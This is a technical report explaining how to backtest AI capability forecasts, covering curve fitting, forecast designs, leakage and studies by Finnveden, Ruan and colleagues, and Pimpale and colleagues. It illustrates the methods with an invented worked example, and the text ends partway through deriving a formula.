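# Backtesting AI capability forecasts against later models

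## What it means to backtest a capability forecast

Forecasters of AI capability usually fit a curve to existing models' test scores and extend it to models that do not exist yet. A backtest applies the same method to past data. A researcher fits the curve only to older or weaker models, uses it to predict the scores of models left out of the fit, and compares the predictions with the scores those models actually got.

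In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Epoch AI ran a small backtest. They had combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score for each of 179 models. They fitted a straight line to the scores of models that had set a new record up to the start of September 2024, then extended it by a year. The models from that year scored slightly higher than the line predicted. Every later record-setter was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and such models were only just appearing at the cutoff.

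Developers and regulators want forecasts like this because safeguards take time to build. A company that expects a model two generations away to break into computer networks unaided can set up access controls before training that model, and a regulator can write rules before an incident occurs. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who backtested six forecasting methods, say they forecast to help people prepare. They concentrate on the best model at each date because it determines which work people can automate and is the most likely source of new risks. There is little evidence on whether such forecasts work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating new ones, and asked for systematic comparison of predictions with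 outcomes.

"A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well," as the statistician Rob Hyndman puts it in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016). Quite different curves can pass close to the same points and diverge right after the last one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents a plateau as a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. It concedes that its own estimates are all in-sample, meaning that each curve is evaluated on the same data used to fit it, as are those of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

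### A worked example

The six models below are invented. Each takes the same 100-question test. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, given as a multiple of Model A's.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 1 | 4% |
| B | July 2023 | 3 | 9% |
| C | October 2023 | 2 | 6% |
| D | January 2024 | 10 | 20% |
| E | July 2024 | 8 | 44% |
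| F | January 2025 | 40 | 74% |

A *frontier model* beats every earlier model on a given measure. C is not one because B had already scored 9%, so a forecaster interested in the frontier drops it. The rule compares a model only with earlier ones, so a researcher can apply it at any past date without knowing which models came later.

Suppose the forecast is made at the end of January 2024, when the forecaster knows A, B and D. That date is the *forecast origin*, and the fit may not use any data from after it. The *lead time* is the gap between the origin and the model being predicted, which is six months for E and a year for F. Textbooks and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) call this gap the forecast horizon, but that term is easy to confuse with "time horizon", METR's measure of task length.

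A straight line through percentage scores sooner or later climbs past 100%, so forecasters mostly use an S-shaped curve:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

Here y is the score as a fraction and x is the time in years since January 2023. The number a sets how steeply the curve climbs, and b shifts it left or right. The score reaches 50% when ax + b = 0. Rearranging the formula gives ln(y / (1 − y)) = ax + b. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, so the forecaster can convert each score to log-odds and fit a straight line. For A, B and D the log-odds are −3.18, −2.31 and −1.39. The best fit has a = 1.79 and b = −3.19, and its curve passes within a quarter of a percentage point of all three scores. It predicts 38% for E and 60% for F.

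E scored 44% and F 74%. The *signed error* is the forecast minus the outcome, so it is −6 points for E and −14 for F, where a negative error means the forecast was too low. (Some statistical papers, including *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, subtract the forecast from the outcome instead.) The *root mean squared error*, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error. Here it is √((6² + 14²) / 2), or about 11 points, even though the fit had looked almost perfect.

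RMSE hides the direction of the misses, since a method that is always 10 points low has the same RMSE as one that is 10 points high half the time and 10 points low the other half. It also needs a baseline for comparison. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, calls for testing against reasonable alternatives, with the criteria fixed beforehand, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend starting with the naïve forecast, which repeats the last known value. Repeating D's 20% gives an RMSE of 42 points, and a straight line through the raw scores gives 30. The S-curve's 11 points are much better than either baseline, but still a large miss for anyone who had planned around 60%.

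A forecaster should also state how far off the forecast might be, and two kinds of range are easy to confuse. A *confidence interval* is a range for a fitted quantity, such as the slope a, for which the standard straight-line fit formulas give a 90% interval of 1.56 to 2.02. A *prediction interval* is meant to contain a future observation. The same formulas give 31% to 45% for E and 50% to 69% for F. With a hundred models in the fit, the confidence interval would become very narrow, while the prediction interval would stay about as wide as the scatter of individual models around the line.

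*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contained the outcome. E's score fell inside its interval and F's fell outside, so coverage is 50%. Calibrated 90% intervals would contain about 90% of outcomes over many forecasts, but two intervals are too few to judge calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of two independent outcomes 19% of the time, and these two are not independent, because an error in the slope shifts both forecasts in the same direction. The narrowness of the intervals is also poorly justified, because it depends on three early points that happened to lie almost exactly on a line and on the assumption that the line continues.

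### The flat ends of the curve

At any score y, the S-curve rises at a rate of a × y × (1 − y). With a = 1.79, that is about 45 percentage points a year at a score of 50%, but only about 7 at 4%. Steep and shallow curves both stay close to zero near the floor, so one or two questions can determine which fits best. If Model A had answered two questions correctly instead of four, the forecast for F would rise from 60% to 77%. If A had answered six correctly, the forecast would fall to 47%. Fitting the raw scores instead of the log-odds would reduce A's influence, but B and D would then determine the slope almost alone.

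A score of exactly 0% or 100% is worse still, since its log-odds are infinite. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. They suspect that their method overrates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them still lie on the flat part of the curve.

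Forecasts are erratic when the origin comes before scores on a benchmark have started to climb quickly. If the benchmark is already nearly saturated at the origin, the forecasts will be excellent but prove very little, since almost any method will predict 97% for a model that gets 98%. The useful period in between can be short. The curve above takes about two and a half years to go from 10% to 90%, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

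Many forecasters work in two steps. They predict a *capability metric*, a single number for a model's general ability, from the model's release date or training compute, and then use an S-curve to convert that number into a score on a particular test. Pimpale and colleagues use two such metrics. The first is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The second is PC-1, the first principal component of a table of models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models.

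### Four designs

In a *hold-out by scale*, the researcher ranks models by training compute, fits a curve to the smaller ones and predicts the scores of the larger ones. A cut at 9 units in the table puts A, B, C and E in the fit and leaves D and F to predict. This suits a developer who can train several small models cheaply and wants to predict how a large one of the same kind will perform, and it doesn't require waiting for later models. But the split ignores release dates, so E, released in July 2024, helps to predict D, released that January. E also beat D with less compute, presumably because of better training methods, which a curve of score against compute leaves out. Pimpale and colleagues make the same criticism of forecasts from compute within one model family, which they say come out too low because they omit advances between families. Developers of most frontier models have also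 stopped publishing their training compute.

In a *hold-out by release date*, the researcher fits all the data up to one date (the origin), predicts what came next, then moves the origin forward and repeats. Forecasting specialists call this a rolling origin, and an expanding window when the old data stay in the fit each time. Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models by date into four groups of roughly equal size, fitted the first and predicted the second, then fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. In the invented data, moving the origin to the end of July 2024 adds E to the fit and raises the forecast for F to 66%, so F's error shrinks from −14 points at a year's lead to −8 at six months. A single origin gives only one lead time per model, so it can't separate the effect of lead time from the peculiarities of each model.

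The drawback is that test windows can be short. A textbook section, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, advises a test period at least as long as the furthest forecast anyone needs. Some of the windows in Pimpale and colleagues' test lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. Results also depend on whether an abrupt change falls inside the window. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses language models as judges to estimate other models' capability from their answers on old benchmarks. It found that judges from before the reasoning era rated reasoning models too low, a failure that a test ending in mid-2024 could not have detected.

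In a *replay of a trend line*, the forecaster chooses one past cutoff date, fits the trend to the data up to it and runs it forward a year or more, as Ho and colleagues did. This tests the long lead times that matter for planning and the claim people make, that a trend will continue. But it yields a single run of errors from one cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can decide the result. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, the introduction of reasoning models, and call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". A cutoff some months later, with a few reasoning models already in the fit, would probably have produced a smaller error.

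Last, somebody can score a *published forecast* when it comes due. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the gold standard because the forecaster cannot have known the answer. The paper is about language models that predict world events, but the same reason applies to capability forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. Waiting for forecasts to come due is slow, and the sample is small and haphazard because each forecaster picked a target and a date to suit some other purpose. A single hit or miss also doesn't show whether the forecasting method was good or lucky.

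### Leakage

The first three designs share a weakness that a published forecast avoids. The researcher works after the period that the method is supposed to predict, so knowledge of that period can slip into the fit. Hewamalage and colleagues define this *leakage* as inadvertently fitting a model with data from the test set or any other information that a real forecaster would not have had. Leakage nearly always makes the method look better than it is.

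Corrected data are the clearest case. Suppose Model D scored 15% at release, and someone re-ran it in 2025 with better tools and got the 20% in the table. A forecaster in January 2024 would have had only the 15% score. Fitting to that score lowers the forecasts to 28% for E and 44% for F, and raises the RMSE from 11 points to 24. Gaps of this size do occur. Pimpale and colleagues measured about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple set of tools, while the best public entry using the same model scored 62.2%.

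To avoid using figures that were revised later, a backtest needs *vintage data*, the numbers exactly as they stood at the forecast origin. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for strictly reconstructing what people knew at each date, accounting for revisions. Paleka and colleagues note that Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. AI records have similar problems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found benchmark versions that did not keep the scale of earlier ones and evaluation procedures that changed over time.

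Hindsight can also affect the choice of method. In January 2024 a straight line through 4%, 9% and 20% would have been a defensible forecast, and it would have missed by 30 points. A researcher who picks the S-curve today, knowing that scores took off, has used the outcome without putting E or F into the fit. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that choosing a model's design, thresholds or regions by their performance on the test data inflates its apparent skill, as does picking the best of several methods on the same test. Hindsight can bias the choice of benchmark too. Paleka and colleagues show that questions written after the event tend to be about things that happened. Similarly, a benchmark that people still discuss today is likely to be one on which models made progress, and a researcher in 2023 could not have known which of the new benchmarks that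 would be.

The hardest leak to spot comes from the capability metric. Pimpale and colleagues stress that an Elo rating has meaning only within the pool of rivals that produced it. If a researcher uses today's ratings for A, B and D, those ratings already reflect matches against E and F. PC-1 has a similar problem. Adding E and F to the table shifts the weights towards the benchmarks that separate them from the rest, which also changes the old models' scores. When Pimpale and colleagues compared capability metrics, they guarded against this by recomputing PC-1 at each origin from the data available up to then, and by leaving out the benchmark they were about to predict.

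Epoch's combined score for an earlier model can change when later models' results are added, because the fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Only refitting at each forecast origin, on the data available then, removes this influence. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so it can drift from one fit to the next. Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, which makes scores from different fits comparable.

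## Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 reported benchmark scores for eight versions of different sizes. In an early forecast, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) fitted curves to these scores and extended them to larger models that nobody had trained yet.

### From prediction loss to benchmark scores

Finnveden related score to *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, instead of to model size. OpenAI had trained all eight versions on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which was inefficiently many, so plotting score against size would not have shown the best score achievable with a given amount of compute. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The fourth version,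 about the size of GPT-2, had a loss of 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% on the right token.

His method has two steps. He first fitted benchmark scores against loss. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant his guess at the highest achievable score. On a test where guessing gets 25% and the ceiling is 95%, for example, a score of 60% becomes 0.5. He then extended the loss itself with a *scaling law*, an equation that OpenAI researchers had fitted to many training runs. In its simplest form such a law reads

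L = c / C^γ + h

where L is the loss, C is training compute, h is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and c and γ are fitted numbers. Finnveden used a version that takes the number of parameters and the amount of training data as inputs. A forecaster can then go from a planned training run to a loss, and from the loss to a score.

Predicting scores through loss makes sense because loss falls smoothly with scale, while scores often do not. Most of Finnveden's categories improved at similar rates along nearly straight lines, but three did not. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words stayed flat over the smaller models and then rose very fast. On ANLI, a set of questions written to fool language models, even the largest GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. Finnveden expected every category to follow an S-curve eventually, but he knew it is hard to tell from noisy data where an S-curve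 bends until there are many points beyond the bend, so he fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He took the S-curves as his median guess and thought they were more likely to be too low than too high.

A little over a year later he had a model to test them on. Google had released PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens of training text, and Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, added its scores to the old chart without refitting the curves. PaLM's average across categories fell right on the forecast. The categories scattered around it:

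| Category | PaLM against the 2020 curve |
|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests) | above |
| Common sense, reading comprehension | on the curve |
| Sentence completion, pronoun puzzles, factual questions | below |

ANLI also rose steeply, about as an S-curve would suggest. Finnveden put little weight on the average because his weighting of the categories was arbitrary, and he gave reasons to think the match made the method look more accurate than it was. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and data using the same scaling law he was testing. Google had also had two years since the GPT-3 paper to improve its training methods, and the curves accounted only for scale. If better methods produced part of PaLM's score, scale alone contributed less than he forecast, and two errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled.

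The scaling law was also out of date by then. DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model had shown that developers following the older law were training models with too many parameters on too little text, and that a better balance would reach the same loss with less compute. Finnveden noted that the newer law would predict faster progress, but he could not simply substitute it, because DeepMind had measured loss on different text with different tokens, so the two sets of losses were not comparable. He switched to the Chinchilla law in 2023, when he added GPT-4 and PaLM-2. That check no longer tested his original forecast, because the new law changes the curves as well as the models' plotted positions. He also cautioned that few unsaturated benchmarks were left, as he had when discussing PaLM.

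### Many model families on one scale

The eight GPT-3 versions form a *model family*, a set of models of different sizes trained with one recipe. Most published families have only three to five sizes, too few to fit a curve reliably. Pooling families gives more points but mixes recipes that differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. For example, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, scores 31% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Microsoft's Phi-2 scores 58% with about a seventeenth of BLOOM's training compute, though that figure excludes the compute other models used to write some of its training text.

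Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to pool them. They suppose that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability, and that the same capability then produces the same score on a given task whichever family the model comes from. For a model in family f, with a capability S made up of a few numbers, this gives two equations:

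S = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

log-odds of the task score = β · S + α

The first has separate constants θ and ν for each family. The second has one set of constants for each task, shared by all families, so a forecaster can fit it on every available model at once. It also works for models such as GPT-4 whose training compute is secret, because S comes from published test scores, not compute.

To measure S, Ruan and colleagues built a table of scores for 77 publicly available models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and reasoning in several languages. They filled in the missing entries, less than 1% of the total, from the pattern of the others, and then computed the table's principal components. The first, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the models, and the first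 three accounted for about 97%. PC-1 is close to an overall average, PC-2 gives extra weight to mathematics and programming, and PC-3 gives extra weight mostly to programming. Within a family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the first equation requires.

The last step maps the three components to a new task. For unscrambling words, the fitted formula was

log-odds = 6.74 × PC-1 − 3.22 × PC-2 − 1.37 × PC-3 − 4.93

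Ruan and colleagues also converted each formula into a more readable scale, the compute that a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match the model in question. On that scale, scores rise much faster on some tasks than on others. The middle column below gives the slopes they published, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Task | Gain in log-odds from ten times the Llama-2-equivalent compute | Where a model at 10% would end up |
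|---|---|---|
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 5.50 | 96% |
| Answering questions in Persian | 2.32 | 53% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 2.22 | 51% |
| School mathematics, reasoning step by step | 2.04 | 46% |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 45% |
| School mathematics, answering directly | 1.09 | 25% |
| AgentBench, a set of multi-step tasks for AI agents | 1.00 | 23% |

The more steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability, the more a small error in estimating a model's capability changes the forecast. If a forecaster overestimates capability by a factor of about three in equivalent compute, a model with a true score of 50% would be forecast to score 62% on AgentBench but 94% on three-digit subtraction.

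### How the held-out models scored

Ruan and colleagues split their models by training compute, using the smallest Llama 2 model as the cutoff, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). They fitted on the 47 models at or below the cutoff and predicted the 30 above it. One of the 30, the largest Llama 3 in the table, used 75 times as much compute as the cutoff. They computed the principal components from the 47 weaker models only and applied the same weights to the rest, which prevents one way that a capability metric can leak information about the held-out models into the fit. They compared their mean squared error on the held-out models with that of two baselines, which fitted the same kind of S-curve, one to raw training compute and the other to the number of parameters. They note that David Owen had earlier fitted curves to compute across model families, despite the families'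 differences in efficiency.

Four of the tasks came from a list that earlier researchers had called *emergent*, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. On all four, the components predicted the held-out models' scores accurately, training compute had a much larger error, and parameter count had a larger error still. With 47 models instead of five, the supposed jumps turned out to be smooth but steep S-curves, and data from models only slightly above chance was often enough to locate the steep rise. The three predictors ranked in the same order on three further tasks, though the components' forecast for converting text into phonetic script strayed from the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their eight benchmarks measures that skill well.

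The components also gave the best forecasts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and taking a majority vote over five attempts at step-by-step reasoning. On AgentBench and a similar test, AgentBoard, the components could not be compared with training compute as a predictor, because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not published their compute figures. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models and reported accurate predictions for them, but this left only two models to predict on AgentBench and one on AgentBoard. When they held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

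To forecast a strong model's subtraction score, the method needs that model's own scores on the other benchmarks, because the weaker models supply only the formula. Ruan and colleagues added a note to a later version of the paper to make this clear. Once a model is trained, its developer can use the method to estimate its score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones. Before training, the developer must first forecast the model's components from compute, within its own family, and the reported errors do not include any error from that step. The comparison with raw compute is therefore uneven, because compute is available before training and benchmark scores are not.

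The weights on the individual benchmarks give another reason for caution. Rewritten in terms of benchmark scores, the formula for three-digit subtraction puts by far its largest weight, 34.27, on XWinograd, a multilingual test of which word a pronoun refers to. If a model gained one percentage point on XWinograd and nothing elsewhere, its forecast for subtraction would rise from 50% to 58%. This is implausible as an account of how models learn to subtract. The formula works as long as new models improve on the benchmarks in the same proportions as old ones did, so it would fail if a developer trained heavily on multilingual text.

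Ruan and colleagues also made some choices with hindsight. They used three components partly because three gave the lowest errors in most of their experiments. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff between fitted and held-out models to a quarter of its usual value, because at the usual value many of the fitted models already scored close to 100% and the forecast was trivial. To test how much the cutoff mattered, they varied the share of held-out models from 60% down to 5%, and for the emergent tasks they also split the models by score instead of compute. On the emergent tasks, three components had much lower errors than the alternatives in seven of the eight setups. The advantage over raw compute looks robust, though the size of the errors depends on the cutoff.

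They addressed the objection about hindsight more directly by publishing their formulas in May 2024 and then testing them on later models. By 1 September, 20 new models from eight families had appeared, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas again extrapolated accurately on the emergent tasks. On school mathematics with direct answers, the predictions were "a bit off", in the paper's words, but they followed the general trend and were better than predictions based on compute. Nobody could have tuned the formulas to these models, but the predictions still used the new models' own benchmark scores, and the longest lead time was about four months.

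*Sloth* (Polo et al., 2024) presents a related law that includes compute from the start. It predicts a few underlying skills from a model's size and the amount of its training text, with a different efficiency for each family, and then predicts benchmark scores from those skills. Because the benchmarks share skills, results on one help predict scores on another, and a developer needs fewer trained models per family. This is closer to the situation of a developer planning a larger run, who knows the model's size and data but has no scores yet. The forecast still needs some evidence of the family's efficiency, which for a new recipe has to come from smaller models the developer has already trained.

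### Single tasks and averages

Finnveden's forecast predicted the average well, but its accuracy varied across the components of that average. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to how researchers score multiple-choice tests. They evaluated models from five families on twelve such benchmarks and examined each step that converts a model's probabilities on a question into a score.

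The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could have written. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, and the score is 1 if that choice is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model gives 40% to the correct one of four options, it is marked right when the other three get 20% each but wrong when one of them gets 60%. If a larger model raises the correct option from 20% to 40% but raises a tempting wrong option from 10% to 50%, the score falls from 1 to 0 even though the larger model is better at predicting the right answer.

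Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's score correlated with training compute at each step of scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did once the probabilities were restricted to the listed options, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The order of the steps, from most to least predictable, held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic they checked. The Brier score, which other researchers had recommended as a smoother alternative to right-or-wrong marking, did not restore the correlation with compute.

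Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel over hundreds of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, and no opposite effect balances this. They think a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, and they found that these probabilities can vary by many orders of magnitude even when the right option's probability is the same. Their evidence is correlational, though. They did not fit curves on small models and test them on large ones, so they give a reason to expect forecast errors but don't measure any. The largest models in their study had 13 billion parameters.

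Averaging over different benchmarks seems to make forecasting easier. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends in the average of dozens of varied tests than in single tests. Ruan and colleagues found the same effect by accident. Raw training compute had failed to predict performance on single emergent tasks, but it gave reasonable forecasts of average performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. They suggest that averaging removed the noise, although the Phi models still lay off the curve. A narrow benchmark is a harder test of a forecast than a broad one, and the error on an average will usually understate the error on any one of its parts. This matters for safety work, where the concern is often a single skill such as breaking into a network.

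### Tests on which every small model fails

All of these methods need some signal from the weaker models, but on a hard test those models may all score near chance. Some researchers fit only models that already score above chance, which requires stronger models. Others replace the score with a smoother quantity, such as the probability of the right answer, but then they are predicting something other than the score of interest. Others let the model try each question many times, which can take a lot of compute.

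van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier in measured steps. They give the model part of a worked solution and call the amount of help H, so that H = 0 is the original test. In *truncation* the model sees the first part of the solution, and at H = 0.5 that is half of it. In *masking* it sees the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out. The solutions leave out the final answer, so the model still has to finish the problem. A third method, *logit mixing*, lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token, with H setting how strongly.

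Their main test bed was Delphi, a series of models that its developers trained by one recipe at ten compute budgets. van Adrichem and colleagues trained models at two more, which made twelve budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without help, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%, and the scores rose smoothly with compute. More help shifted the whole curve towards smaller models. The law that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted puts both effects into one S-curve:

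score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute (or of the number of parameters) and σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^−x). F is the floor at which small models score, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts help into an equivalent increase in scale. If it were 2, showing half the solution would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The fit uses the small models' scores at every level of help to estimate both slopes, and the forecast for a large model is the value of the law at H = 0.

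The baseline was an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores. It underestimated the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9% by 13 points when fitted to models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and by 12 points when fitted to models up to 10²². The hinted law, using logit mixing, came within 3 points when fitted only to models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, an ordinary curve through the two smallest models of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts missed by 3.0 points. Over Delphi and four families of chat models, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

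Those medians come from cases that suit the method. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded combinations of family and test in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero, which left the cases where the scores constrain an ordinary S-curve least. The averaged forecast beat the ordinary one in 17 of 19 comparisons, but these covered only five pairs of family and test. Within each pair, the target was always the same largest model, and each successive fit included more small models. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were far too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were far too high beyond a tenfold extrapolation, so the average was accurate because two large errors cancelled. Logit mixing did not have this problem. Its mean error over nine fits was 3.3 points, and its worst was 6.6, when the fit used models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. It did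 need several copies of most models, trained from different random starting points, and with one copy at each compute budget its mean error was 10.2 points.

They also tried Finnveden's method on the same series of models, predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. Fitted only on small Delphi models, it predicted a score of almost zero for the largest and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the second step had to fit an S-curve to scores near the floor. Adding eleven outside models that were already good at the test fixed the second step. Forecasts were still poor when the Delphi models in the fit were much smaller than the target, because the target was on a steep part of the curve, where a small error in loss becomes a large error in score. A developer working beyond the scale of every public model would not have those outside models.

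Hints only help forecasting if a model's ability affects how well it uses them. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless hint, which gives the model the full answer with probability H. Every model that scores zero unaided then scores exactly H, so the results don't show which of these models is closer to succeeding. A partial solution separates them because better models can finish more of the problems.

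Someone also has to supply the solutions. GSM8K includes them, but for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, van Adrichem and colleagues got them from Anthropic's and OpenAI's frontier models of 2026, which could already solve the problems. Those models did not exist when Qwen2.5 was released, so a forecaster at the time would have needed people to write the solutions. Hints can therefore forecast a frontier model's score only on problems that somebody has already solved and explained.

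### Larger is not the same as later

Ruan and colleagues split their models by compute, so some of the "weaker" models are newer than some of the "stronger" ones. The 47 weaker models include the smaller versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen1.5, both from 2024, while the 30 stronger ones include BLOOM from 2022 and the largest first-generation Llama from 2023. The formula was therefore fitted partly to models whose training recipes did not exist when some of the target models came out. That would be leakage in a forecast by date, but it is harmless when the question is what more compute does. It even helps, because a shared formula is less likely to fit a wider range of recipes by chance.

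The variety in the table gives some protection against changes over time. It includes models trained mainly on program code, on many languages and on synthetic text, and a formula that holds for all of these may also hold after the next change. But all 77 were pretrained models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues list heavier use of compute when answering, which reasoning models rely on, among the things they had not studied. Their method also assumes that benchmark questions have not leaked into the training text. If newer models' training text contains more of the eight benchmarks, their components will be inflated and the forecasts for other tasks will be too high.

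The models in *Hinted Scaling Laws* are even closer together. Van Adrichem and colleagues predict the largest model in a family from the smaller ones, and they point out that Delphi is the only family in which nothing but scale changes. In the other families, they cannot tell how much of the error comes from their law and how much from differences in how the developers built each size. Even a perfect result on Delphi would show only that a developer can forecast a larger run of the same recipe, not how well next year's best model will do, since its developers will probably have changed the recipe.

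Only two of these tests had a real gap in time between the fit and the outcome. The formulas that Ruan and colleagues published in advance were tested against about four months of new releases, and Finnveden's curves against a little over a year. The effects of scale and better methods are hardest to separate in Finnveden's test, because PaLM differed from GPT-3 in both.

Waiting longer brings another problem, because models approach the maximum score on the tests that define capability. GPT-4 scored 96% on ARC-Challenge and 95% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Both are among the eight benchmarks used to compute the components. A much stronger model could gain only a few points on either, so its components would barely change, and any forecast based on them would level off too early. Forecasters therefore have to keep replacing the benchmarks in the capability metric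 as models improve.

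## Predicting later models from their release dates

Outsiders rarely know how much compute next year's best model will use, and nobody has its benchmark scores yet, so a forecaster may have only a date to go on. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well a date works in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran publicly downloadable models through a fixed set of tests, and kept only models that also had an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena.

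The leaderboard has six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and BBH is BIG-Bench Hard. MATH Lvl 5 contains the hardest problems from a competition mathematics dataset, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. MUSR tests reasoning over long stories, and MMLU-PRO is a harder version of MMLU.

### Six routes to a score

A one-step route fits an S-curve directly to the scores on one benchmark:

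y = σ(ax + b)

This is the curve from the worked example, with σ for the S-shaped function, and x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. A two-step route goes through a capability metric z, which is either PC-1 or Elo:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Two inputs and two metrics make four two-step routes, and the two direct ones bring the total to six.

Developers often train a small model on much more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's pretraining compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss under that law. Their figures leave out later tuning and any compute a model uses while answering.

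They fitted the one-step curves and the straight lines to frontier models only, but fitted the S-curve from metric to score to every model, because they expected a given level of capability to produce the same score whether or not the model had set a record. A model is on the frontier if no model with a smaller x has a higher score. This is the usual meaning of a record when x is the date, but it selects different models when x is compute. In the invented table at the start of this report, Model D is on the frontier by date but not by compute, because Model E scored 44% with 8 units of compute and D scored only 20% with 10. Model C is on the frontier by compute but not by date, because the earlier model that beat it used more compute.

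The date routes and the compute routes are therefore fitted to different models, and if scoring follows the same rule, they are also tested on different models. The compute version can also introduce hindsight. E came out six months after D, so a researcher has to select the frontier again at each origin to avoid dropping D because of a model that didn't exist yet.

Substituting the straight line into the second equation of a two-step route gives

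y = σ(ecx + ed + f)

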